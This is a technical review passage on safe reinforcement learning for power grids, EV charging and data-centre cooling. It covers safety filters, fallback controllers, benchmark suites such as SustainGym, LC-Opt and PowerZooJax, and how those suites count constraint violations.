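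Take a single bus, or connection point, on a feeder. The model predicts that the proposed action will bring its voltage to 1.06 p.u., and the limit is 1.05. The model also assumes that each megavar (Mvar) of reactive power the inverter absorbs lowers the voltage by 0.02 p.u. If d is the extra absorption, the filter solves

minimise ½ d²  subject to  1.06 − 0.02 d ≤ 1.05

and the answer is d = 0.5 Mvar. Now suppose the true sensitivity is 0.01. The same 0.5 Mvar lowers the voltage by only 0.005, so it ends at 1.055 p.u. The filter solved its problem correctly, and the voltage is still too high.

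An error of this size is realistic. *HetGPS* (Wang, Nimalsiri and colleagues, 2026) scaled the response in a standard linear feeder model by 0.31 after calibrating it against full power-flow calculations.

New measurements help with this kind of error. If the filter measures 1.055 and repeats the calculation, it absorbs another 0.25 Mvar and the voltage falls to 1.0525. Each correction halves the excess, as long as sunlight and load stay constant. A biased meter is worse because new readings contain the same error. If the sensitivity is right but the meter reads 0.005 too low, the filter absorbs 0.25 Mvar and the voltage again ends at 1.055. The meter now shows 1.05, so the filter makes no further correction.

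The designer can protect against a wrong sensitivity by planning for the worst plausible value. If the model uses 0.01, the filter absorbs 1 Mvar, and the voltage ends at 1.05 if the true sensitivity is 0.01 and at 1.04 if it is 0.02. This may be more reactive power than the grid needs or the inverter can absorb. An inverter with 0.3 Mvar to spare cannot satisfy even the original constraint, so the quadratic program has no solution unless the filter can also cut the solar panels' output.

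With several inverters, the projection also determines how the correction is divided among them. If two inverters have sensitivities of 0.02 and 0.01, the closest correction is 0.4 Mvar at the first and 0.2 Mvar at the second. This is the smallest change to the proposal, but not necessarily the cheapest, because the projection minimises distance without accounting for the cost of each change.

Chen, Donti and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization*, used a projection to keep voltage within limits on a simulated 37-bus feeder with 21 solar systems. Their linear voltage model has a known error bound, so they tightened the permitted set of actions to allow for that error. They tested the controller over a week of one-second steps, simulating the grid with the full power-flow equations. Voltage stayed between 0.95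 and 1.05 p.u. throughout, even on the first morning, when the neural network's weights were random. A standard droop rule broke the limits 22.3% of the time, but the comparison somewhat favours the projection because only the projection could reduce solar output.

Because of the margin, the projection wasted more solar energy than an optimiser that used the exact equations, which could run the voltage right up to the limit. But the optimiser took 1.02 seconds per solution on a laptop, longer than the time step, while the projection took 8.6 milliseconds. The filter and the simulator used the same line data, so the week-long test showed the effect of the linear approximation but not of errors in the line data. A benchmark in which the filter and simulator share every equation is an even weaker test, because the filter's predictions cannot be wrong.

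Chen and colleagues also applied the projection to heating a simulated building, where it sometimes failed. On some cold mornings, three hours of full heating could not bring the room up to the comfort range. No action satisfied the limits, so a better model would not have helped at that moment, and the heating would have had to start earlier.

### Checking that a safe path remains

A filter that looks only one step ahead can permit an action that makes a later breach unavoidable. Suppose a server room is at 26.0°C, its limit is 27.0°C, and its cooling system responds so slowly that the temperature rise per step can change by at most 0.2°C between steps. The last rise was 0.4°C, and the policy proposes an action that would make the next one 0.6°C. The room would reach 26.6°C, so a one-step check would allow the action. But even with the strongest possible cooling afterwards, the next two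 rises would be 0.4°C and 0.2°C, and the room would reach 27.2°C.

A predictive safety filter accepts a first step only if it finds a complete safe path that starts with that step. Here the largest acceptable first temperature rise is about 0.53°C. The next rises can then be 0.33°C and 0.13°C, and the room stops warming at 27.0°C.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, write the filter as an optimisation over a plan of N actions:

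minimise over u₀, …, u_N₋₁: ‖û − u₀‖
subject to  x₀ = the measured state,  xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ),  every xᵢ and uᵢ within its limits,  x_N in S

Here f is the model, and S is a set of states in which a known, simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Only u₀ has to resemble the proposal. The other actions form a backup plan that only has to be safe, whereas MPC would also optimise the performance of the whole plan.

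The filter applies u₀, measures the new state and plans again. If it cannot find a new N-step plan, it follows the remaining N − 1 steps of the old one. If planning keeps failing, the old plan eventually brings the system into S, where the simple controller takes over. With a perfect model, one successful plan at the start is therefore enough to keep the system within its limits indefinitely.

Real models have errors, and the errors accumulate along the plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the limits more at each successive step. The limits shrink by a fraction

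εᵢ = ε (1 − √ρⁱ) / (1 − √ρ)

at step i, where ε sets the size of the margin and ρ describes how quickly feedback can correct a deviation from the plan. In their example, a simulated pendulum that must swing upright without overshooting, ε is 0.02, ρ is 0.99 and the plan has 20 steps. The tightening grows from nothing at the start to about 38% at the end. A long plan thus leaves little room unless feedback corrects errors quickly.

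They prove that for every ε, a small enough model error ensures that the limits hold at all times with a chosen probability, provided the first plan exists. They do not derive how small the error must be for a given plant, but propose finding out by simulating many starting states and possible models, which is how they chose the pendulum's margins. The controller learned to swing the pendulum up in eight attempts without breaking a limit, and the filter intervened less as its model improved. For a cooling plant, the guarantee would similarly depend on whether the simulated models included one close to the real plant.

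If the error is larger than assumed, the system can reach a state from which neither a new plan nor the rest of the old one works. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail in this way. They propose a second optimisation problem with soft limits, which always has a solution and steers the system back towards states where the original filter works. This lets the system recover, but it cannot undo a breach that has already happened.

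### Policies that can output only safe actions

A designer can also build the policy so that every output is safe, which avoids solving an optimisation problem at each step. Tabas and Zhang (2021) do this for grid frequency in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*. They first compute a robust controlled-invariant set, a set of states in which some controller can keep the system forever, whatever disturbances occur within an assumed range. If the set lies inside the operating limits, an action is safe when it keeps the next state in the set under every disturbance in the range, and a policy that always picks such an action never breaks the limits.

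The remaining task is to make a neural network pick only from the safe actions, which change with the state. It is easy to keep a network's outputs v between −1 and 1. Tabas and Zhang stretch that range onto the safe actions with what they call a gauge map:

action = K x + (‖v‖∞ / γ(v)) · v

K x is the action of a simple linear controller already known to be safe. ‖v‖∞ is the largest component of v in absolute value, and γ(v) measures how far v, starting from K x, reaches towards the edge of the safe set.

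As an example with a single action, suppose an inverter may safely absorb anything from 0.5 to 1.2 Mvar, and the linear controller would absorb 0.8. The map turns a network output of −1 into 0.5 Mvar, 0 into 0.8 and 1 into 1.2. An output of 0.5 gives 1.0 Mvar, halfway between the linear controller's action and the upper limit. The network can therefore choose any action in the safe range and none outside it.

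The proof assumes a linear model and bounded disturbances, and the bound must cover everything the linear model leaves out. If a line trips or a cloud bank cuts solar output by more than the designer allowed for, the state may leave the set that the proof covers, and there may then be no safe action to choose. Allowing for larger disturbances makes this less likely, but it also shrinks the set of safe actions and can leave none.

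In simulations of a nine-bus system, the set-based policy cost less to run than the safe linear controller. *Data-Driven Constrained Control for Power Systems* (Tabas, 2024) compared it with a policy trained with penalties. The penalised policy was staying within the limits by the end of training but broke them in a later test. The set-based policy stayed within them when tested from the same starting point with the same disturbances. The comparison shows that a clean record late in training is weak evidence of safety, but it does not test the assumption about the range of disturbances.

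Tabas notes that this approach needs more knowledge of the system than is available when several controllers act separately, as voltage-regulating inverters with only regional measurements do. Tabas and Zhang also point out that a proof of stability, which some learned voltage policies offer, does not by itself ensure that voltage stays within its limits, because voltage can leave the allowed band before settling at an acceptable value.

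Some limits are equations, such as a requirement that a charging operator draw exactly 30 kW across three ports. In *Reduced Policy Optimization for Continuous Control with Hard Constraints*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2023) have the policy choose only as many actions as the equations leave free, then solve the equations for the rest. If the policy assigns 12 and 10 kW to two ports, the third must get 8. If the third port can take only 7 kW, an iterative correction moves 1 kW to the others while keeping the total at 30. The method needs explicit formulas for the limits in terms of the current state and action. Ding and colleagues can convert a limit on the next state into that form only if the current state and action fully determine the next state, which they do not when cars arrive unexpectedly.

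### Known limits and a fallback action

Operators often have a conventional controller that they trust, and a filter can switch to it instead of calculating the nearest safe action. *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions* (Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues, 2022) presents two methods that only need to check whether each proposed action is safe.

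In SafeFallback, a fallback controller's action replaces any proposal that fails the check. The learner then stores two experiences. One records the fallback action and its result, and the other records the rejected proposal with the same result and a penalty. In GiveSafe, which has no fallback controller, the learner receives a penalty for each rejected proposal and must propose again until one passes.

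Ceusters and colleagues tested both on a simulated site with a boiler, a heat pump, a combined heat and power unit, and heat and battery storage. Heat production had to match demand to within 15%. They predicted each machine's heat output using models fitted to historical operating data, with average errors between 0.34% and 1.37% of the machine's range. The fallback was a priority rule that ran the combined heat and power unit first and the boiler second. The table shows averages over five runs. Reward is relative to a trained policy with no filter, and the mismatch is relative to total heat demand.

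| | Reward before training | Reward after training | Mismatch before | Mismatch after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 35.5% | 100% | 146.0% | 21.0% |
| Projection | 77.8% | 104.0% | 15.6% | 10.4% |
| SafeFallback | 94.6% | 102.9% | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| GiveSafe | 82.8% | 98.2% | 15.0% | 10.0% |

SafeFallback performs well at the start of training because an untrained policy fails most checks, so the priority rule chooses most of the actions. After training, projection earned slightly more, but at the start it exceeded the 15% tolerance. Ceusters and colleagues attribute this to the linear formulas in their projection, which were less accurate than the fitted models in the other two methods.

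They describe the guarantee of both methods as hard but acknowledge that it depends on stating the limits accurately. When they replaced two of the fitted models with simple linear formulas, SafeFallback's initial mismatch rose from 7.0% to 7.6%. The increase is small, but 15% is a wide tolerance to test against. The mismatch figures are also totals, so they do not show how large the mismatch was in the worst quarter of an hour.

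SafeFallback assumes that the fallback action is safe and does not check it. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning* (2024), a study of a home energy system, shows why such a check matters. It uses projection for ordinary corrections and a fallback when the proposed action is too far from any permitted action. The fallback puts the battery in its standard mode, then runs the safety layer again to set the car's charging power. Without this second check, charging at the maximum could have tripped the main circuit breaker.

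GiveSafe works only if a safe action exists and the learner soon proposes one. If 5% of random proposals pass the safety check, the search takes 20 proposals on average, and 1% of searches take more than 90. If no proposal can pass, the search never ends. A deterministic trained policy would also repeat a rejected proposal forever, so GiveSafe needs some randomness or continued learning in service. SafeFallback is the safer choice for an operator with a proven conventional controller, and Ceusters and colleagues also prefer it.

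### A limit relative to the trusted controller

The methods so far need a model that predicts when a limit will be broken. Anytime-competitive RL replaces that model with a trusted incumbent controller and some general bounds on how the plant behaves. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, require that at every step h of every run

J(h) ≤ (1 + λ) J†(h) + h b

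J(h) is the total safety cost the learned policy has incurred so far, and J†(h) is what the incumbent would have incurred under the same conditions. The learned policy may exceed the incumbent's total by a fraction λ, plus b for each step. Suppose the cost is measured in degree-minutes above a temperature limit, λ and b are both 0.1, and a step lasts five minutes. If the incumbent would have accumulated 5 degree-minutes in the first hour (12 steps), the learned policy may accumulate at most 5.5 + 1.2 = 6.7 degree-minutes.

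The difficulty is that nobody can observe J†, because the incumbent is not running the plant. Yang and colleagues instead limit how far each action may depart from the one the incumbent would choose in the present state:

Γ · ‖a − a†‖ ≤ D

Γ is an upper bound on the extra present and future cost that one unit of departure from the incumbent's action can cause. D is an allowance for that extra cost, which grows at every step and shrinks with each departure. If Γ is 0.4 degree-minutes per degree of setpoint and the first allowance is 0.1 degree-minutes, the policy may move the setpoint by 0.25°C. If it copies the incumbent for four steps, the allowance reaches 0.5 and the policy may move the setpoint by 1.25°C, assuming Γ is constant. Measured costs can raise the allowance further when they show that the incumbent would also have incurred substantial costs. If the policy proposes a larger departure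 than the allowance permits, a projection reduces it to fit.

To calculate Γ, the designer must know how sharply costs and future states can respond to a change of action. The incumbent must also respond smoothly to the state, and two of its runs that start from slightly different states must stay within a known distance of each other. Overestimating these quantities is safe but restrictive, since doubling Γ halves the permitted departure. If the true Γ is 0.8 but the designer assumed 0.4, a permitted move of 0.25°C can add twice the allowed cost.

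Yang and colleagues give data-centre cooling as a motivating case because its rule-based controllers have long records. But many of those rules switch chillers and pumps on and off at temperature thresholds, where a tiny difference in temperature changes the action completely, so these controllers are not smooth in the sense the proof requires. The method is better suited to continuous controls, such as temperature setpoints. Droop control also fits the smoothness assumption, because its output varies continuously with voltage.

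The guarantee is relative to the incumbent, so if the incumbent overheats servers, the new policy may too. It also limits only the running total of violations. With b = 0.1, a policy that has stayed within the temperature limit since midnight has an allowance of at least 14.4 degree-minutes by noon. The bound alone would let it use this allowance to run at nearly 3°C above the limit for five minutes.

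The constraint can also reduce performance, because it excludes the best actions if they are far from the incumbent's, and further training cannot close the gap. Yang and colleagues tested the method on scheduling computing work around the carbon intensity of electricity. It never broke the constraint, while ordinary and constrained RL sometimes did. They did not test it on a cooling plant.

### Training with the filter or without it

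A designer can add a filter to a trained policy or include it from the start of training. A policy trained without the filter may keep proposing actions that the filter has to correct. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, call the result chattering, in which the policy repeatedly proposes actions that would breach a constraint, the filter blocks them and the system oscillates. They saw poor tracking on a small drone when they added the filter only after training. Training with the filter made the flight smoother and more accurate, and in simulation it also prevented breaches during training and sped up learning. On a cooling plant or a feeder, chattering would make setpoints jump back and forth, which could wear out valves and tap changers.

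*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a safety filter need not limit what a policy can learn. A policy trained with the filter can still reach the best performance possible within the safety limits, as long as the same filter stays in place when the policy is deployed.

Learning can still be slow when a projection corrects the policy's actions. In the one-bus example, suppose the inverter must absorb at least 0.5 Mvar. Proposals of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 Mvar all become 0.5 and earn the same reward, so the rewards give no indication that 0.4 was closest. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They compare treating the projection as part of the environment with placing it inside the policy, where learning updates pass through it. Under mild assumptions, the best achievable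 values are the same, but aliasing does more harm in the second design because the projection removes the part of the update that would move the proposal towards the safe range.

The usual remedy is to penalise the size of the correction. If the penalty is the squared correction, the penalties for the three proposals are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, so reducing the penalty moves the policy towards 0.5. With suitable penalties, Markgraf and colleagues found that a filter inside the policy matched or beat one in the environment across a range of tasks. Chen and colleagues also use such a penalty. In their building test, passing updates through the projection during training gave about 8% lower heating demand than applying the same projection without doing so. The results varied by almost as much between random seeds, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

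The main argument against training with a filter is that the policy may perform badly without it, because training never includes the outcomes of the actions the filter rejected. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues accept this risk because they assume the filter will always run, and they note that penalising corrections reduces the policy's dependence on the filter. *FAITH* (2026) relies more heavily on the filter. Its policy maximises reward with no safety term and learns about limits only through the filter's interventions. The filter is itself learned, partly from stored examples of unsafe steps.

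In a plant, a filter can stop working when a sensor fails, a solver runs out of time or a communication link drops. The charging controller of Yuan and colleagues missed its target only when its protective layer was switched off, which shows how much such a layer can hide a policy's weaknesses. An operator can check for these weaknesses before commissioning by running the policy in simulation with the filter disabled, and recording how often and how strongly the filter intervenes when it is on. If the policy needs frequent large corrections, the fallback controller should take over whenever the filter stops, because the policy alone has not learned to stay within the limits.

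## Benchmark suites and how they count violations

A benchmark suite is a set of simulated control tasks with a common interface, fixed data and agreed scoring, so that research groups can compare learning methods. Several suites now cover charging, cooling or voltage. They differ in what they leave out of the simulation and how they score violations, and both choices affect how far an operator can rely on a good safety score.

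### From robots to energy systems

Early safe-RL methods were typically tested on simulated robots like those in Safety Gym. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) criticise most safe-RL benchmarks for still concentrating on robotics and continuous control. Industrial operators also have to decide which machines to run, keep them running for required minimum times and meet demand that falls due hours later. In such problems, a tiny change in an action can turn a permitted schedule into a forbidden one, which makes learning unstable.

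Ramanujam and colleagues' suite has nine planning and scheduling tasks, including the scheduling of power stations and grid batteries, each with an explicit safety cost. Most of the tasks are deterministic, so optimisation software can find the best possible reward for comparison. They call a task reasonably solved if a policy comes within 35% of that reward and keeps its safety cost below 25. They tried eight safe-RL algorithms on eight case studies. Five of these were reasonably solved by at least one algorithm, but no algorithm solved the other three, which concern blending and production scheduling. Some algorithms had quite different safety costs in the final evaluation than at the end of training.

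Every task uses the same pass mark of 25, although the costs are in different units. Some costs also include a penalty for commands that the simulator clipped, so a total of 25 has no fixed physical meaning.

More broadly, Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025) complain in *Gym4ReaL* that researchers usually validate RL in idealised environments with unlimited samples and harmless exploration. They describe Safe-Control-Gym, a suite built for safe RL, as one of several that imitate some real-world difficulties without addressing real problems directly. The six tasks in *Gym4ReaL* include a dam, a water network and a battery on a local electricity grid. But they put physical limits into the reward as weighted penalties, so a CMDP method has no separate safety cost to work with. Ramanujam and colleagues raise the same objection to SustainGym, the best-documented of the charging benchmarks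 considered here.

### Charging at two Californian sites

*SustainGym*, by Yeh, Li and colleagues, includes electric vehicle charging as one of its five energy-system tasks. The simulator reproduces Caltech's 54-port garage and a 52-port site at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. It replays charging records from autumn 2018 to summer 2021, or generates artificial days from a statistical model fitted to those records. The controller sets each port's charging signal every five minutes for a day. The simulator models the three electrical phases separately and accounts for how a battery's charging rate changes as it fills.

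The records do not identify car models, so every simulated car has a 100 kWh battery. The simulated garage starts empty at midnight, although as many as 12 cars have stayed overnight. Yeh and colleagues also leave out grid and communication failures.

The limit on current is part of the reward, which is the profit on energy delivered minus a penalty for exceeding network limits and a charge for carbon emissions. By default, the penalty is one US cent per kWh of excess, which is too low to deter overloading if the site earns more than that on each extra kWh.

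The published baseline results avoid this problem because Yeh and colleagues ran a projection during both training and testing, which reduced the penalty for network violations to zero. The scores therefore compare profit and emissions, and cannot show which learner would stay within the wiring limits without the projection.

SustainGym is distinctive for testing distribution shift, a change in conditions between training and use. Yeh and colleagues trained charging policies on summer 2019 and tested them on summer 2021, after the pandemic had changed when drivers came and went. Policies trained on 2021 data generally did slightly better. Most of the learned policies, with the exception of one multi-agent version, earned no more than random actions, while MPC was more consistent. Because the projection ran in every case, the tests could show the shift reducing a policy's return but could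 hardly detect a loss of safety.

SustainGym also has a data-centre task, in which the controller caps the computing capacity available each hour to move work to times when electricity is cleaner. The simulation contains no temperatures, so the task does not test cooling.

### Cooling a supercomputer

*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) simulates the liquid cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Coolant carries heat from the server cabinets to a warm-water loop, which takes it to cooling towers. One learned controller adjusts the temperature of the water leaving the towers. Another sets the coolant temperature and pump flow for each cabinet, and uses valves to divide the coolant among groups of servers.

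The simulator uses workload and weather data from Oak Ridge, and the paper reports that engineers have validated the underlying model against Frontier's operation. The simulator does not model cooling systems that combine air and liquid, or temperatures inside individual chips. The paper leaves wider ranges of weather and AI workloads to future work, so the results are mainly evidence about one plant in a narrow range of conditions.

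The tower controller's reward falls as the towers use more power, and the cabinet controller's reward falls as the servers get hotter. The temperature limit is not part of either reward or of a separate safety cost. Naug and colleagues use the limit only afterwards, when they calculate the percentage of time that server groups spent between 20°C and 40°C.

On a test system with five cabinets, a conventional controller kept the servers in range 76.9% of the time, with an average tower power of 237 kW. The best learned controller kept them in range 95.6% of the time with 207 kW, which still leaves about an hour a day out of range. The score also counts 19°C, 41°C and 60°C as equal violations, so an hour of slightly overcooled idle servers lowers it as much as an hour of dangerous heat.

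A version that could not move the valves cut tower power to 218 kW, but its time in the temperature range fell to 64.9%, below that of the conventional controller. Energy figures should therefore be reported with temperature figures.

Naug and colleagues adapted the conventional controller from an ASHRAE guideline that they acknowledge was not written for data centres. It leaves servers out of range almost a quarter of the time, so it is probably a weak stand-in for the controller in a working plant, unless the range is narrower than operators need. Naug and colleagues present the benchmark as the first stage before tests on hardware.

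Another suite, SustainDC, covers workload scheduling and energy-efficient operation in data centres, according to Salaorni and colleagues.

### Voltage, flexible demand and a data-centre microgrid

Wang and colleagues used the MAPDN simulator to study solar inverters and voltage control. PowerZooJax, from Pan and colleagues, is broader, with two tasks on electricity markets and high-voltage transmission and three on a 33-bus feeder, a 141-bus feeder and a data-centre microgrid. It uses public grid models, demand records from Australia and Britain, British solar output and electricity prices, and records of computing work at Google.

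Each PowerZooJax task outputs the reward and the safety costs separately. The two feeders have a permitted voltage band of 0.94 to 1.06 p.u., slightly wider than MAPDN's, and the controller acts every half-hour. A simulation with half-hour steps cannot show a three-minute voltage swing from a passing cloud.

On the 33-bus feeder, the controller manages six flexible loads and can delay part of their demand by up to two hours or cut it altogether. The reward counts only the energy lost in the lines and does not penalize unmet demand. Pan and colleagues trained proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RL method, on this task. PPO reduced daily line losses from 2.89 to 1.94 MWh and almost eliminated voltage violations, but it did so by cutting about 17 MWh of demand a day. Few customers would accept this to save less than 1 MWh, yet PPO ranks first on both of the benchmark's headline measures.

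In the microgrid task, cooling is one of five actions, alongside computing work, a battery and a diesel generator. The model gives the whole server area a single temperature. Under ordinary conditions, the servers never overheated and power never ran short with any of the controllers, including one that did no scheduling. The suite defines harder versions with more heat or less backup power, but the published scores for this task are for ordinary conditions. They show that learning reduced energy use, costs and emissions, but not that it helped to prevent overheating.

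### Four ways to score the same evening

Suppose two charging controllers share a transformer limit of 42 kW. Over the same two hours, they produce these average loads in each quarter of an hour:

- Controller A: 43.5, 43.5, 43.5, 43.5, 43.5, 43.5, 38 and 38 kW
- Controller B: 41, 41, 50, 41, 41, 41, 41 and 41 kW

Both deliver 84.25 kWh, so they differ only in how they exceed the limit.

| Measure | A | B | Better score |
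|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 75% | 12.5% | B |
| Overload energy | 2.25 kWh | 2.00 kWh | B |
| Squared excess × time | 3.4 kW²h | 16 kW²h | A |
| Worst excess | 1.5 kW | 8 kW | A |

B scores much better than A on violation rate because that measure ignores the size of each breach. The two are nearly equal on overload energy, but if that is the safety cost and the budget is 2.1 kWh, B passes and A fails. Squaring the excess before summing it puts A ahead, as does looking only at the worst moment.

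Which controller is better depends on the equipment. If a circuit breaker trips at 48 kW, controller B cuts off every car and controller A does not. If a transformer starts the evening already hot, A's ninety minutes above the limit could matter more than B's fifteen. A benchmark that reports only how far the load exceeds the limit, or only for how long, in effect counts only one of these kinds of damage.

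A violation rate can be defined in several ways. If one bus out of 33 is outside its voltage band all day, the rate is 100% when counting time steps with any bus outside the band, but 3% when counting each bus separately. PowerZooJax reports the average number of buses outside the band for its 33-bus feeder, but the number of time steps with a violation for its 141-bus feeder. Neither figure measures how far the voltage was outside the band, although the simulator calculates this.

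The choice of measure matters in PowerZooJax's transmission task, where an operator who saw only the violation rates would underestimate how much a Lagrangian version of PPO improves on plain PPO. Plain PPO overloaded lines in 35.5% of steps and the Lagrangian version in 5.9%, a sixfold difference. The average total overload in a day fell by a factor of about 140, from 247.67 to 1.76 in the benchmark's cost units, so the average overload per violating step fell by a factor of more than 20.

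The same task's pass condition is stricter than a budget. A policy passes only if it never overloads a line or runs short of reserve generation. No controller passed, and even one that kept every generator running overloaded lines in 3.5% of steps.

### The 141-bus test and limits that do not bind

A limit binds if it restricts what a controller can do. PowerZooJax's 141-bus feeder is an example of a safety test in which a limit does not bind. Four batteries, four solar inverters and four flexible loads each have their own learned controller, which receives the nearby voltage and a summary of the whole feeder. All twelve controllers share one reward, the negative of the power lost in the lines. Separate costs apply to voltage outside the allowed band, overloaded lines and device problems, such as wasted solar power or commands that a battery cannot carry out.

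Pan and colleagues trained the controllers five times and tested each version on 30 days of 48 half-hour steps. In the table, a violation is a step in which voltage leaves the band. The tightened band runs from 0.96 to 1.04 p.u., and the load-stress test uses the normal band with higher demand.

| Controller | Line losses, normal demand (MW) | Violations per day, normal | Violations per day, load stress | Violations per day, tightened band |
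|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.2052 | 0 | 0.93 | 8.73 |
| Droop control | 0.2031 | 0 | 0.33 | 5.97 |
| RL, fixed voltage penalty | 0.1974 | 0 | 0.23 | 4.91 |
| RL, penalty doubled | 0.1974 | 0 | 0.23 | 4.91 |
| RL, Lagrangian | 0.2051 | 0.0067 | 0.83 | 7.94 |

Under normal conditions, leaving every device idle produced no violations. A learned controller that also produces none has therefore shown only that its own actions did not push the voltage out of limits, which is much weaker evidence than keeping a troubled feeder within them. The Lagrangian version caused an average of 0.0067 violations a day, which corresponds to a single half-hour in 150 test days.

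A record of 150 days without a violation is also a small sample. Even if the days were independent, it would be statistically compatible with violations on up to about 2% of days, or about seven days a year.

Under the tightened band, RL with a fixed penalty had 44% fewer violations than no control, droop control had 32% fewer and the Lagrangian version had 9% fewer. The researchers did not retrain any controller for the narrower band but scored the same actions against a stricter limit, as the unchanged line losses confirm. The test therefore measures how much margin each policy happened to leave, not how well each method learns to obey a limit that restricts it.

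These violations were also shallow. The idle feeder never left the normal band, and its voltage never rose above 1.00 p.u., so its 8.73 violations a day must all have been voltages between 0.94 and 0.96 p.u. The same holds for droop control and the two fixed-penalty versions.

The fixed-penalty controller probably did well because its reward already favoured higher voltage. It reduced losses mainly by coordinating reactive power. Supplying reactive power near the loads reduces the current along the feeder, which lowers both the losses and the voltage drop. On this feeder, where the only danger was low voltage, reducing losses therefore also helped keep the voltage within limits. Doubling the voltage penalty changed almost nothing, as one would expect if the controller seldom incurred it.

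The result may not carry over to a feeder with too much solar power. Even when Pan and colleagues doubled the solar capacity, voltage stayed at or below 1.00 p.u., so their tests did not include the high voltages that many researchers want learned inverter control to correct.

The comparison also doesn't show that Lagrangian methods are bad at voltage limits. Training adjusts a Lagrange multiplier in response to breaches, and this feeder had almost no voltage breaches. The Lagrangian version also used one multiplier for all three kinds of cost. Wasted solar power or refused battery commands may have raised it and reduced use of the devices, even though voltage was fine. Pan and colleagues report that this version did use the devices less, because it held its estimated costs near their budgets.

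The 33-bus feeder is a better test of the voltage limit because the idle controller violated it there, leaving an average of 0.21 buses outside the band per step. PPO reduced this average to 0.0003, but it cut demand heavily. A Lagrangian version reduced the average to 0.017 and cut demand much less, though it had higher line losses than PPO. Pan and colleagues explain that once violations became rare, there was little signal for updating the multiplier, and the policy settled into cautious behaviour that still left some violations.

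A reader can first check the safety score of a controller that does nothing. If that score is perfect, the safety scores cannot rank the other controllers. It also helps if a conventional controller or an optimiser can meet the limit in the same test, because otherwise a failure may only mean that the task was impossible.

### Speed, repeatability and stress tests

Pan and colleagues argue that slow simulators have slowed progress in the field. They cite a transmission-grid benchmark, MARL2Grid-TR, whose baseline results took roughly 120,000 hours of processor time. Most such simulators run on ordinary processors while the learning runs on graphics chips, and passing data between the two at every step wastes time. PowerZooJax runs both on the graphics chip. Training on the 141-bus feeder for 10 million steps, about 570 simulated years, took 79 seconds, while the conventional versions took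 more than 16 hours. The speedup was only about eightfold for the data-centre microgrid, whose simulation was already fast.

Fast simulators help with safety testing because rare breaches take many simulated days to find. At the highest reported rate, the 141-bus simulator could run a million days in about two minutes. The published safety results use 150 days per controller, so much larger tests are possible. Larger tests would also need new conditions, either from longer records or from a credible model of extreme days, because replaying the same demand and weather records would not add a heatwave that the records lack.

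Benchmark suites have clear advantages over comparisons in which each group builds its own simulator and tunes its own baseline. With fixed data, published settings and several training runs, another group can reproduce a result and check whether an improvement is real or due to a lucky random seed. Pan and colleagues separate training days from test days and report confidence intervals for the main results. Ramanujam and colleagues include the exact optimum, which shows how much reward a safe policy gives up.

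Stress tests change one condition and measure how much performance worsens. PowerZooJax includes tests with higher demand, less renewable power, tighter limits and reduced backup generation. In its transmission task, cutting every line's rating to 85% of its original value raised PPO's overload rate from 36% to 49% and the Lagrangian version's from 6% to 16%. The rate rose only from 3.5% to 5.0% under the conventional but expensive rule of keeping every generator running.

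These tests cover changes that the designers thought of and could express as a number in the simulator. A plant can also fail because of a stuck valve, a biased meter or a lost connection, often when demand is high. In PowerZooJax, the present state, the action and the recorded demand and weather fully determine the next state, so equipment never fails unexpectedly. Ramanujam and colleagues added random machine failures to one maintenance task, which shows that a benchmark can include such events. Yeh and colleagues and Pan and colleagues both state that good performance in their suites does not guarantee good or safe performance on a real system.

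## Simulation experiments in data-centre cooling

Most evidence on learned control of data centres comes from simulators. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) covers 28 control studies, of which 18 used only simulation or recorded data and five reached physical hardware or a working facility. As with the voltage projection, a simulated test is weaker evidence of safety when the safety layer and the simulator use the same equations.

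### Early work with temperature in the reward

Early studies mostly treated the temperature limit as a fixed penalty in the reward. *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization* (Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) connected a learner to EnergyPlus, an open-source program that simulates heat and energy use in buildings. The simulated data centre had two server rooms, each with a single air temperature. The learner set the temperature and flow of the cooling air for each room, and the reward favoured low power use and temperatures near 23.5°C.

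After training on weather from three American locations, the policy used 22% less power than EnergyPlus's built-in controller, and 99.6% of temperature readings were between 22°C and 25°C. After training on San Francisco weather alone, it used 19% less power, but only 88.2% of readings were in that range across five test climates. The built-in controller kept all readings in the range. Only the weather differed between training and testing, so errors could easily be larger in a real building.

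*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies free cooling, which blows outside air through the servers and needs little refrigeration. Tropical air is humid, and contaminants that absorb its moisture can corrode the hardware. Mixing in hot exhaust air from the servers lowers the relative humidity but raises the temperature, so the limits on temperature and humidity conflict.

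The first version used fixed penalty weights. A later version with Lagrange multipliers saved more energy and had fewer breaches. The multipliers responded to temperature and humidity averaged over a recent window, not to each reading.

Le and colleagues trained the policy in models that they had checked against data from a testbed with eight server racks, because trial and error on real equipment could have overheated the servers. They used no separate safety layer, so safety depended on how well the models matched the testbed. On 1,059 recorded samples, a neural network predicted the supply air temperature slightly better than physical equations did, with a typical error of 0.57°C rather than 0.76°C. But Le and colleagues recommend the equations when the data may not cover every state the learner could visit, because the network may predict poorly in unfamiliar states.

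### Safari: imitation, prediction and correction

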